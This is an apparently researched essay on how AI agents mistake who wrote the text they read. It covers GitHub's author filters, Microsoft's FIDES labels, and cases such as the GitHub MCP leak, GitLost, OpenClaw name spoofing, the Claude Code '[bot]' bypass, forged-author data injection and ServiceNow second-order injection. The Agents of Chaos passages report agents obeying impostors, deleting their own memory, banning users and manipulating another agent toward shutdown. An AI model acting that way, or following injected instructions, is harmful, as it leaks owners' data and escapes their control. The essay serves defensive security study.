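If nobody configures the filter, GitHub applies a minimum level of "approved" on public repositories. On private and internal repositories it applies no minimum, so the agent reads everything.

In a private repository, every item has a base level of "approved", so setting the filter's minimum to "approved" removes only items that someone has blocked, refused or voted down. To remove anything else, an administrator would have to set the minimum to "merged", which also removes all ordinary discussion.

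The reasoning is presumably that someone had to let each person into a private repository. That access is decent evidence that a person is trustworthy, but weaker evidence that their text is safe. If the employee in accounts filed the web page's repair steps as an issue in the company's private repository, the issue would count as approved, and by default no filter would be running.

### Lockdown mode

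GitHub also has a simpler filter for agents that run elsewhere and connect through its MCP server. The server offers GitHub's functions as tools using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs, shows why such agents need a filter. The researchers set up a user with one public repository and several private ones, then posted a hostile issue in the public one, as any stranger could. The user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. The leak included the user's salary, plan to move abroad and private project names.

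Every tool in this attack worked as designed, and the agent had the user's permission to read all the repositories involved. It was a confused deputy, using the owner's access on behalf of whoever wrote the issue. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs pointed out that many people choose "always allow" and stop checking. They argued that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server alone, and proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak regardless of who wrote the issue.

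Lockdown mode instead filters content by author. According to GitHub, an agent working with a public repository receives only content from people with push access. The agent gets an error if it requests a single issue or pull request by anyone else. If it requests comments or reviews, the server omits those by people without push access. Private repositories are unaffected. Requiring push access is stricter than integrity filtering's approved level, because members of an organisation don't necessarily have push access to all its repositories.

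It is less clear whether lockdown mode would have stopped the Invariant Labs attack. When GitHub announced the mode, it named tools that read a single issue or pull request and its discussion, but not the tool that lists a repository's issues. The agent found the hostile text while going through such a list. If the list includes each issue's full text, an agent could still read a stranger's instructions there. Integrity filtering does cover lists, and in GitHub's sample log it removes a new user's item from one.

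The same release added a clean-up step, on by default, that strips invisible characters, hidden HTML and other text that people can't see. This matters because a maintainer who approves an issue can vouch only for the text they can see.

### What filtering by author achieves

These filters remove most strangers' text without judging its wording, so the rewording that defeats detectors doesn't help a stranger. When the minimum trust level is set to "approved", the gateway removes the message however it is worded. GitHub Next gives this as the reason for the design. To get past the filter, the attacker needs an inside account or an insider who will approve, merge or repost the text.

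The filter removes text from honest strangers as thoroughly as text from attackers. A bug report from a new user may be what the agent was supposed to handle. A maintainer can approve such reports one at a time, which means doing some of the work the agent was meant to save, or lower the minimum and lose much of the protection.

### GitLost and its missing setting

An attack published on 6 July 2026 looks at first like a failure of this kind of filter. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the security company Noma Security got an agentic workflow to publish a private file. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and body and replied in a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's notes from a customer meeting, included a request for the private file among its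 questions, and posted it in a public repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this, but the researchers tried variations until a small change in phrasing got past them.

Whether the integrity filter also failed depends on how it was set. *GitLost*, mcp.directory's analysis of the same attack, reproduces the workflow's configuration. The settings at the top of the workflow file don't specify a minimum level. The compiled version, which GitHub runs, includes the filter but takes the minimum level and the permitted repositories from variables filled in at the start of each run. The published configuration therefore doesn't establish how strict the filter was.

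Under the default GitHub now documents, a stranger's issue in a public repository would not reach the agent unless someone approved it. The issue in Noma's test could have reached the agent in several ways. For example, the default may have been different at the time. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a description of the product's security design, lists lockdown mode as already supported and controls based on an author's role as still to come.

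The filter may also have treated the issue as approved. Noma ran the test on its own repositories, and an issue from an account that owns the repository passes the filter regardless of its content. If so, the attack doesn't show how the filter treats issues from strangers. Alternatively, the workflow may have copied the issue's text straight into the agent's prompt. The gateway checks only the results of tool calls, so it would not have checked that text.

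mcp.directory counts integrity filtering among the defences that GitLost defeated. The configuration doesn't support that, since the minimum may have been low enough to admit anyone.

People also disagreed about whose fault the leak was. The workflow's own permissions covered only the repository it ran in, but the researchers had given it a separate, broader access token that let it reach the private one. Developers who commented on the test issue objected that GitHub's documentation tells users to grant access to as few repositories as possible, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also treats the workflow as misconfigured. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and that some real organisations probably use one broad token for convenience. That seems fair, though nobody has counted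 how many do. The researchers also assigned the issue themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for an employee or an automatic rule to do it. Levi reports that other triggers worked as well.

GitHub's other protections include keeping passwords and tokens away from the agent, limiting its network access and holding its output until it finishes. Software then checks whether the workflow allows that kind of action, how many actions the agent has requested and whether the text contains secrets or unwanted links. GitHub Next relies on these layers to limit the damage from a compromised maintainer. They would help, but the harmful action in GitLost was a single comment of a kind the workflow allowed, and an ordinary project file may contain no passwords or links for the checks to find.

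The secrecy rule for writing would have prevented the leak described in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Once the agent had read a private file, the rule would have forbidden the public comment, whoever wrote the issue. GitHub was tracking the tags that this rule needs but not enforcing the rule. *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix, and Noma's researchers say that code can't fix it, but that is true only of the model's tendency to follow instructions in an issue.

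### Microsoft's labels and defaults

Microsoft enforces both kinds of label in FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. As Microsoft documents it, every piece of content is either trusted or untrusted, and is also public, private or "user identity", the most sensitive class, which covers things such as credentials and personal data. When several texts come together, the combination gets the lowest integrity I and the highest confidentiality C among them:

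I = min(I₁, …, Iₙ) and C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ)

The integrity part is Biba's low-water mark. GitHub's gateway removes a stranger's issue and leaves the agent's trust level unchanged, while FIDES lets the issue in and treats the rest of the run as untrusted. An agent that sorts bug reports can work with all of them, but once it reads one from a stranger, it can no longer use any tool that refuses untrusted input. In its default mode, FIDES also keeps the untrusted text away from the main model. A second model with no tools summarises the text, and the summary counts as untrusted too. The confidentiality part would stop a leak like GitLost, because a tool that posts public comments can refuse to run once private text is present.

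In FIDES, the developer of each tool decides how to label the data it returns, whereas GitHub looks up the author's role. Microsoft describes trusted data as data the developer controls, and its examples are the system prompt, signed configuration and an "internal database". The first two are reasonable, since the developer or a colleague wrote them. A company controls its internal database in that it runs the server and decides who can log in, but the contents can come from anyone. The help-desk database in the accounts example would mostly hold messages from customers and vendors. If the developer follows Microsoft's example and marks the whole database as trusted, a hostile sentence in a ticket becomes trusted too.

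FIDES can avoid this by letting a tool label each item separately, which Microsoft recommends for sources that mix trusted and untrusted data. Microsoft's sample code marks the text of GitHub issues as untrusted because outsiders write them. A help-desk tool could do the same for everything a customer typed, provided the database records which parts the customer wrote.

By default, content with no label counts as trusted and public, but the output of a tool that declares no labels counts as untrusted and public, so that forgetting to label a tool does less harm. Elsewhere, though, the documentation says that such a tool's output takes the combined label of its inputs, which would make an unlabelled web-search tool's results trusted if the query was trusted. Microsoft states the untrusted default in two other places, so the software probably follows it, but a developer would be wise to test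 this or label the tool.

Microsoft describes the default for tool output as failing closed, meaning that mistakes make the system too restrictive, but this is true only for integrity, not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads payroll records, FIDES treats the records as public, and a rule against posting private text won't stop the agent from publishing them.

In the accounts example, the default label for the vendor's repair steps would depend on who copied them. FIDES would treat the steps as untrusted if the agent fetched the web page with an unlabelled tool, but as trusted if the employee pasted them into a message and the developer had added no label.

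## How agents mistake who wrote a message

GitHub's filter and its lockdown mode both start by looking up who posted a text. If the lookup returns the wrong person, the agent will trust the wrong text even if every later rule works as designed.

Many agents take orders through chat services such as Slack and Telegram. They check each message's sender against an allowlist of people who may command the agent. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent, works this way. Its agents can often read files and run commands on the machine that hosts them, so an impostor who passes the allowlist may be able to do the same.

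### Names that users can change

A chat service usually identifies a sender by a permanent ID that it assigns to the account and by a readable name that the user can edit. OpenClaw's code for several services accepted a match on either.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) uses Nextcloud Talk as an example. An operator might put "alice" on the allowlist, meaning the account whose permanent ID is alice. OpenClaw checked the sender's ID against the list and, if it didn't match, checked the sender's display name. Any other user could therefore change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The analysis counts thirteen advisories (public notices of a security flaw) for this mistake, on services including Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage.

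OpenClaw fixed the Telegram version of this flaw in February 2026. Telegram accounts have a permanent number and, optionally, a username that the holder can give up or transfer. If a trusted contact gave up their username, an allowlist entry that was correct when the operator made it became wrong. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28480*, an attacker could then obtain the recycled username and pass the allowlist.

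OpenClaw's developers had deliberately accepted usernames for convenience. One of their automated tests confirmed that a listed username was accepted, and the fix reversed that test's expected result. The developers also supplied a repair tool that looks up which Telegram account holds each listed username and replaces the username with that account's number. This saves operators from looking up the numbers themselves, but if a username had already passed to someone else, the tool would presumably record the new holder's number and make the mistake permanent.

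The same flaw then turned up on other services. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the Slack flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) gives the Discord flaw the same score, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) gives the Matrix flaw 8.8. Release 2026.5.3 fixed the Slack flaw, and 2026.5.7 fixed the other two. What an attacker could do depended on what the operator had allowed the agent to do.

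These later flaws were harder to spot. According to VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, the code might correctly compare permanent IDs when a message arrived, but it had built its list of IDs at startup by looking up the names the operator had typed. An attacker who took a listed name before a restart could therefore get their own permanent ID onto the list and pass every later check.

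SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* points out that an attacker on Slack only had to belong to the workspace and correctly guess a listed name. In a company, the attacker could be a contractor or a junior employee who changed their account name to the finance director's. The fixed version accepts only permanent Slack IDs unless the operator turns on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* says the repetition arose because developers wrote the code for each chat service separately as the project grew. It argues that one shared function for checking identity would have prevented all thirteen flaws. That is probably right for the flaws it describes, but the startup problem shows that the shared function would also have to control how names get onto the list.

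A permanent ID also doesn't reliably identify the sender if the message did not come from the chat service. Services deliver messages to an agent over the web and usually sign them with a code computed from the message and a secret key. The same analysis found ten advisories in which OpenClaw failed to check that code properly, often because it made an exception for requests that seemed to come from the local machine or a proxy. Without the check, someone who could reach the agent's web address could presumably forge a message with any sender ID.

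### Trusting every bot

A program can also identify an account correctly but get its type wrong. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found this mistake in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the company's coding agent inside a repository. By default, the agent could change the repository's code, issues and automated workflows, so the action was supposed to start only for people with write access.

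The function that checked this looked up the account's permissions unless the account's name ended in "[bot]", which marks it as a GitHub App (a program with its own GitHub identity). It approved those accounts without a lookup, on the assumption that a repository's administrators choose which apps to install and so must have approved any app that turned up.

But anyone can create a GitHub App, install it on their own repository and use it to open issues in any public repository, even one where the app isn't installed. GitHub correctly reported that an app had opened the issue, but the action treated the app as one an administrator trusted. An attacker could open an issue with hostile text that got the agent to reveal the workflow's credentials, then use those to change the code. The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action itself and reached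 every project that used it.

The action had two modes. In tag mode, it responded when someone mentioned Claude in an issue or comment. In agent mode, it ran a prompt that the developer had written in advance, for example to sort each new issue. Tag mode blocked the attack because it also checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a human. Agent mode lacked this second check. According to a comment in the code, the check was meant to stop bots from triggering one another in endless loops, so tag mode seems to have been protected partly by luck.

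RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Four days later Anthropic fixed it by adding the same check to agent mode, so that apps could no longer start the workflow by default. The company rated the severity of the reported vulnerabilities at 7.8 out of 10.

GitHub's integrity filter also treats bots specially, but it approves only "known bots". That is safer if "known" means a list of specific bots that someone has vetted. Excluding every bot would be simpler, but many projects depend on bots for routine work such as updating software packages.

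RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues turned off the permission check, because a project that wants help with strangers' reports has to let strangers start the agent. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar configuration in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent. A better identity check would not have helped, because the workflow was open to everyone.

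### Leaving the check to the model

OpenClaw's allowlist and Anthropic's permission function were ordinary code, so they made the same mistake every time. Some agents use the model to identify who wrote a message, which is less predictable because its answer can change between conversations.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks, giving them their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run commands. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher kept asking Ash for private information until it refused to deal with them, then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused.

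The same person then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris", and this time Ash accepted it. At the impostor's request, Ash deleted the files holding its memory and settings, changed its own name and gave the impostor administrative access. The earlier refusal had no effect because it was recorded only in the first channel's history, which Ash didn't have in the new channel.

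After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to get Ash to email all its contacts a false accusation against someone. Several people had tried impersonation and failed before anyone succeeded, and a handful of case studies can't show how often it would succeed in general.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. They call this a partial fix because not every service offers a stable ID. It also relies on the model to compare the sender's ID with the owner's every time, whereas a few lines of code could do this before any message reached the model.

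Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the agent asks the wrong person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points to another incident in the same study, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both times, the non-owner who had requested the reset answered.

### Forged authors inside genuine messages

Even when software identifies the author correctly, the model may misread the result. An agent that fetches the comments on a GitHub issue receives each one as a record containing the author's name, the author's role and the comment. GitHub fills in the name and role, so the commenter controls only the comment. Quotation marks and brackets show where each field ends. A conventional program follows this punctuation exactly, so it can't mistake text in a comment for an author's name, but a language model only estimates where each field ends and may make that mistake.

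In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put text in a comment to imitate the end of one record and the start of another that named a maintainer as its author. Models often read the fake record as a separate, genuine comment by the maintainer.

Write I for the agent's instructions, T for the data it can rely on (such as author fields), U for the data an outsider controls and A for the attacker's addition to U. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as if A were among its instructions:

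model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, it behaves as if A were among the reliable data:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

The second kind of attack leaves the user's task unchanged, so defences that look for foreign instructions tend to miss it. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to apply the fix that the maintainer recommended and to ignore advice from anyone else. The agent tries to comply, but it mistakes a stranger for the maintainer and runs the stranger's command. The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All three asked the developer for permission before running the command, but their explanations repeated the mistake, so a developer would probably have agreed.

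Choi and colleagues tested six models from late 2025 on simple questions about such records, for instance who wrote the first comment. The imitations fooled the models 31% to 43% of the time. Against GPT-5.2, imitations with the wrong punctuation, which a conventional program would have rejected, worked about as well as more exact ones, so the attack is hard to filter. Removing everything that might pass for punctuation cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less, but it damaged web addresses and file paths. The models' accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72%.

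The team then attacked an agent running on GPT-5.2 as it did office tasks. Ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injections 49.1%, so training had almost eliminated the first problem while leaving the second. The defences compared as follows:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
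| Progent (checks each tool call against a policy) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version (tracks where each value came from) | 0% | 36.5% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector trained to recognise prompt injection, caught none of the 108 data injections. The random codes add little overhead and work fairly well as a defence because an attacker can't predict what a genuine field name will look like. They failed mostly when the agent processed a whole list, such as a payment history it had to total, and included the forged entry with the real ones. CaMeL's strict version stopped every attack but prevented the agent from finishing most of its work.

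GitHub's integrity filter should be less vulnerable to forged authorship because the gateway, not the model, reads the author field. The gateway drops a stranger's comment, including any text in it made to look like a maintainer's. A workflow lacks this protection if it lets in everyone's comments and tells the model to trust only those from maintainers.

An attacker can also pretend to be the agent. In another of Choi and colleagues' attacks, the description of a pull request contained a fake record of the agent fetching the code and finding it harmless. The agent mistook this for its own earlier work and merged the change without looking at the real code.

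Ye and colleagues similarly imitated a model's reasoning, the notes it writes to itself before answering. They hid a command to upload a secret file in a web page, and all but one of the models they tested obeyed it at most 2% of the time. When they added a passage that justified the upload in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test using requests for forbidden information, absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). The models seem to have accepted the passages because of their apparent author, largely regardless of whether they made sense.

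### A label against a forged header

A developer might try to prevent this by attaching a clear warning to outside messages. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested what happens when the message contains a claim that competes with the warning. In the test, a remote agent used A2A, a protocol that lets agents send one another tasks, to ask the receiving agent to install a tool that would send back a decoy secret file.

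Han used two labels. The weak one stated only that the message arrived over A2A. The strong one named the sender, marked the message as untrusted, and warned against following its instructions or disclosing secrets, and the system prompt repeated the warning. In half the runs, the attacker began the message with one line claiming that it came directly from the user.

The experiment tested three agent programs, each running five Chinese models, with 20 runs for every combination, or 1,200 in all. The figures below show how often the model failed to refuse, even when other safeguards then stopped the attack.

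| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged header | Strong label | Strong label, forged header |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | not tested | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label helped a great deal when nothing was forged. On Claude Code, one forged line removed most of that benefit and left the strong label no better than the weak one. On OpenClaw, the forged line did not significantly change how well the strong label worked. Han's comparison can't isolate the cause because the programs differ in many ways at once, including how they assemble the prompt. The Claude Code results also don't measure how Anthropic's models behave, since the program was running other companies' models.

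The size of the labels' benefit is uncertain too. Han ran the unlabelled tests on different days from the rest. A smaller experiment compared no label with the weak label on the same day. The weak label still did better, but the gap shrank to 10 percentage points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, and neither gap was statistically significant. All the runs used one kind of attack, which did not adapt to the defence.

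The strong label could also keep agents from carrying out harmless requests. When Han had the remote agent ask for a calculator tool to be installed, OpenClaw always installed it, with or without the label. On Claude Code, the label took GLM-5.3 from installing the tool every time to refusing every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's installation rate fell from 95% to 15%, mostly because Claude Code's own protection for sensitive files blocked the installation.

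The agent's memory mattered more than either label. In one set of 20 runs on Claude Code with the strong label, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to refuse 10% of the time. That rate rose to 80% when its memory contained a record of a similar task that had gone well, and fell to zero when it contained a record of a failure.

### A link in the agent's memory

An agent's memory looks like a safe source because the agent wrote it. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a public website where the researcher could still edit it.

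The researcher later added "holidays" to the document, each with rules for how agents should behave that day. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to try to make other agents shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, it sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make that agent shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with other agents without being asked.

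Ash wrote the link, but the researcher wrote the rules it led to. Checking who last edited the memory file would not have revealed the problem, because the file never changed. The software would have needed to record who could edit the linked document, or save a copy of the text when Ash agreed to it. A saved copy would at least have kept out the later additions, but the researcher had also helped write the original.

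### What a verified sender proves

The usual defense against false identities is to check permanent IDs or digital signatures. If the software has confirmed that a message came from the chat service, the permanent ID shows which account sent it. A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from the text with a private key and others check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text.

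Either method would have stopped the renamed accounts on Slack and Discord, but not the "[bot]" attack, because GitHub had identified the app correctly and the mistake was in how the action handled that information.

Choi and colleagues' results suggest that Han is too optimistic in arguing that forged headers stop being a problem if the agent can verify where a message came from. In their attacks, the model believed a false author field inside the comment even though the real author fields were accurate. If the software verifies a signature and then just adds "verified sender" to the prompt, an attacker can imitate those words too. The software itself has to act on the result, for example by withholding a message or disabling certain tools.

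*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) combines prompt and software defenses for nine agents at a healthcare company. The prompt carries information about each message in a structured envelope and marks outside content as untrusted. Separate software keeps passwords away from the agents and limits which internet addresses they can reach, even when the model is wrong about who wrote a message.

Verification also can't show who is using the account, which may have been stolen. Shapira and colleagues saw how hard this possibility is for agents to handle. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents rightly suspected a trick, but they checked by asking the Discord account itself and took its reply that it was still Andy as proof.

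In this test the account was safe, so the agents reached the right conclusion, but a thief would have given the same answer. The agents also found it reassuring that they agreed, even though both were relying on the same account. When the researcher offered other evidence, such as a photograph, they rejected it because the person making the claim controlled it. That was reasonable, but it would also have shut out a real owner who had lost the account. An owner can avoid this by setting up a second way to prove their identity in advance, such as a hardware key that doesn't depend on Discord.

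A signature doesn't show that the sender wrote the text, either. If the accounts employee's company signed every internal message, a valid signature would cover both the employee's own sentence and the stranger's instruction below it to send out the customer list.

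## What a hostile or compromised insider can do

An agent can identify a sender correctly and still trust text it shouldn't. A trust label based on the sender is right only if the account's owner was using the account, meant well and wrote the text.

### Kinds of insider

A malicious insider is an employee or contractor who turns against the organisation. Suppose an accounts clerk who is about to leave for a competitor puts a note in a shared folder, worded to make the finance director's agent send out the customer list. The note passes an identity check because the clerk is a real employee using their own account.

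If an attacker steals an account, the record correctly identifies the account but wrongly attributes the input to its owner. The attacker may have bought the password, tricked the owner into typing it on a fake login page, or copied a login token from an infected laptop. GitHub Next concedes that its filter would still approve comments from a maintainer's stolen account.

A patient impostor can gain an organisation's trust by doing good work, without stealing an account. In 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes to XZ Utils, a small compression library that most versions of Linux include. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, the unpaid maintainer, to share the work. Jia Tan became a maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor that could have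 let its makers run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed it on 29 March 2024 after investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long.

No AI agent was involved, but the case is hard for any scheme that trusts authors by role. Under GitHub's levels, Jia Tan's comments would have counted as approved and the code as merged. Those labels would have matched all the evidence available at the time, since Jia Tan did hold the role and most of the work was good.

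Companies also hire impostors who use stolen identities. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, describes North Koreans who get remote programming jobs this way. Verizon links them to about 15,000 possible stolen identities. Because a typical worker uses three to five at once, Verizon roughly estimates that the workers may number in the low thousands. Some employers were surprised to learn that the impostors were among their best new recruits. Most seem to have been after the salary, and Verizon couldn't confirm suggestions that they also help state hackers get in. An impostor who only wants a salary still has an insider's account and could misuse it later.

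The last kind is the honest employee who pastes in a stranger's hostile text, as the one in accounts did with the repair steps.

A defence against one kind of insider often does nothing against another. A hardware key makes an account much harder to steal, but it doesn't stop the departing clerk, who already has one. A background check might have caught some of the North Korean workers, but it would have cleared the employee in accounts, whose only mistake was trusting a web page.

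### How common each kind is

Verizon's report covers 22,625 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Several of its figures concern insiders, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 22,345 breaches with a known type of actor | Breaches in which an employee, contractor or other insider played a part, including by mistake |
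| 1,750 | All 22,625 breaches | Mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person |
| 766 | All 22,625 breaches | Insiders' misuse of access they legitimately held |
| 13% | About 20,000 breaches, leaving out mistakes and misuse | Breaches that began with the abuse of credentials such as passwords |
| 39% | The same 20,000 | Breaches that involved credential abuse at any stage |

The 766 cases of misuse are the closest figure here to a count of malicious insiders, but most of these insiders meant no harm. Convenience was the motive in 60% of cases, typically when someone emailed company files to a personal account to work from home. If that share holds for all 766, about 300 breaches, or a little over 1% of the total, involved insiders who wanted money, revenge or secrets for someone else.

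The true share is probably higher. Verizon warns that insiders are hard to detect because they use authorised access, and that a recent fall in the figures is partly due to changes in which organisations supply its data. The share of breaches involving insiders, including through mistakes, ranges from 5% in manufacturing to 22% in education, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

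Stolen credentials played a part in 39% of the 20,000 breaches, or about 7,800, which is ten times the number of misuse cases. Some of those credentials will have belonged to customers or programs, so this isn't a count of hijacked employees. The 13% figure is down from 22% the year before, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into helping, as a separate first step. Under the old method the figure would have been 16%.

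Verizon records who was behind a breach, so it classifies a thief who uses an employee's password as an external actor. An author filter would treat the same thief as an insider because it looks only at the account. The "88% external" figure therefore doesn't show that text from inside accounts is safe, since many of those external attackers would have looked like insiders to an organisation's agents.

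Verizon counts former employees as external. CERT, the security division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, includes people who used to have authorised access in its definition of insider threats, along with harm done by accident. CERT's definition fits AI agents better because a former employee's notes and tickets usually stay in the company's systems with an employee's name on them, and an agent may read them years later.

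These figures describe people who stole or lost data in ordinary ways. None measures attacks on agents, so they are only a rough guide to how many people would try to steer an agent if they could.

### The odds across 2,000 accounts

Even when each insider is very unlikely to cause trouble, a large organisation has a lot of them. As an illustration, suppose an agent trusts text from 2,000 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of compromise in a given year, independent of the others. The chance that all 2,000 stay safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, so the chance of at least one compromise is:

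1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

An organisation that trusts every inside account would wrongly trust an average of two a year, and at least one in about six years out of seven.

The 0.1% figure is invented, and the result depends on it. At 0.01% per account, the chance of at least one compromise falls to about 18%. The number of accounts matters just as much. At 0.1% per account, an agent that trusts only the 20 people who work on its task faces a 2% chance, and the chance passes 50% at 693 accounts. A large company's public GitHub project may well have more trusted accounts than that without anyone having decided to trust so many people.

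Independence is the weakest assumption, because one phishing campaign or leaked password file can expose many accounts together. If the 2,000 accounts are compromised in blocks of ten, with the same 0.1% chance for each block, the average is still two accounts a year. The chance of any compromise drops to 18%, because there are only 200 blocks, but the bad years are much worse because an attacker gets ten accounts at once. A rule that a second employee must confirm each request works well against one stolen account but poorly against ten, because the stolen accounts can confirm each other's requests.

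A compromise also does no harm by itself. The attacker has to realise that an agent reads the account's text, and the model has to do what the text says. Current models resist most attempts, as Dziemian and colleagues' tests showed. The 86% is therefore the chance that an attacker gets to try from a trusted position, and the chance that an attack succeeds is much lower.

### A junior employee's note and a manager's agent

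Companies already assume that some employees will be careless or dishonest, which is partly why they don't give everyone access to everything. Ordinary access control sets permissions separately for each person and resource. A junior employee can read the team's folder but not the payroll, and can request a payment but not approve it. A label that marks text only as internal loses these distinctions, because it gives the junior employee's note the same standing as the finance director's.

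An agent usually runs with the permissions of whoever started it, not those of the person who wrote the text it reads. Without an agent, a hostile author can do only what their own permissions allow. If their text can steer another user's agent, they can also do what that user is allowed to do. A junior employee who steers a director's agent might therefore gain access to the payroll and the company's bank account.

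This also raises the odds that an attacker can attempt administrator-level actions. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 accounts belong to administrators, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a given year. The chance that someone takes over at least one administrator's account that year is about 4%. But if administrators' agents read and trust notes from all 2,000 accounts, an attacker can attempt those actions from any of them, so the relevant chance is again the 86% chance that at least one of the 2,000 is taken over. A company that spent years reducing its number of administrators might lose much of the benefit by giving the remaining ones an agent that reads everyone's tickets.

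Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated the problem in 2025 on ServiceNow, which many large organisations use for help-desk tickets and other internal requests. Costello created an account that could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, used it to open a ticket with hostile instructions in the description, and waited for an administrator to use an agent on the ticket.

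The administrator made a harmless request for an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent normally only read and summarised tickets, but ServiceNow's agents can call on one another. The attacker's instructions led it to bring in a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the attacker's text stays in a record until a more privileged user's agent reads it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a hostile user the administrator role and to email the contents of records outside the company.

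ServiceNow's access control blocked the low-level account from reading the confidential ticket directly, but it let the agent read the ticket because the agent was running with the administrator's permissions. No check compared those permissions with those of the person who had written the instructions. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The attacker therefore needed only an account that could open a ticket. In most companies, every employee has one, and customers may too. An author filter that admitted only employees would have blocked customers' tickets but let Costello's through.

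ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying that the finding was alarming because it wasn't a bug. Three default settings made this behavior possible: the available models supported recruiting other agents, the software put agents published to the same channel on one team, and it let them discover one another.

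The result calls for some caution because Costello chose which agents to install, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack. The attack also depended on tools that could act without a person's approval. AppOmni advises companies to require approval for powerful tools and to separate agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records. Neither measure depends on who wrote the ticket, so both are useful against hostile employees as well as hostile customers.

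In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reported a similar weakness in July 2026 in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and tracking the work on it. Hidden instructions could make a coding agent use a developer's permissions to reach sensitive data. People outside a project generally get read-only access at most, even when the project is public, so an attacker would normally need either an account with some write access to the project or a member who copied the text in for them. The attacker would not need the developer's level of access.

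That makes it a different threat from the hostile GitHub issues in the Invariant Labs test, which any stranger could post. Requiring a project account excludes most people, but not a contractor on one small project whose text a senior developer's agent happens to read. Stripping hidden text, as GitHub now does, wouldn't be enough either, because an insider could write the instructions openly and make them look like ordinary project notes.

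An obvious fix is to limit the agent to P(u) ∩ P(a), which is what both the user and the author are allowed to do. This amounts to the rule of thumb that David C passed on. It would have stopped the theft in Costello's test, because the attacker could not read the confidential ticket. It would also sometimes stop legitimate work. An employee who reports a fault usually isn't allowed to assign the ticket to an engineer, but the administrator may want the agent to assign it.

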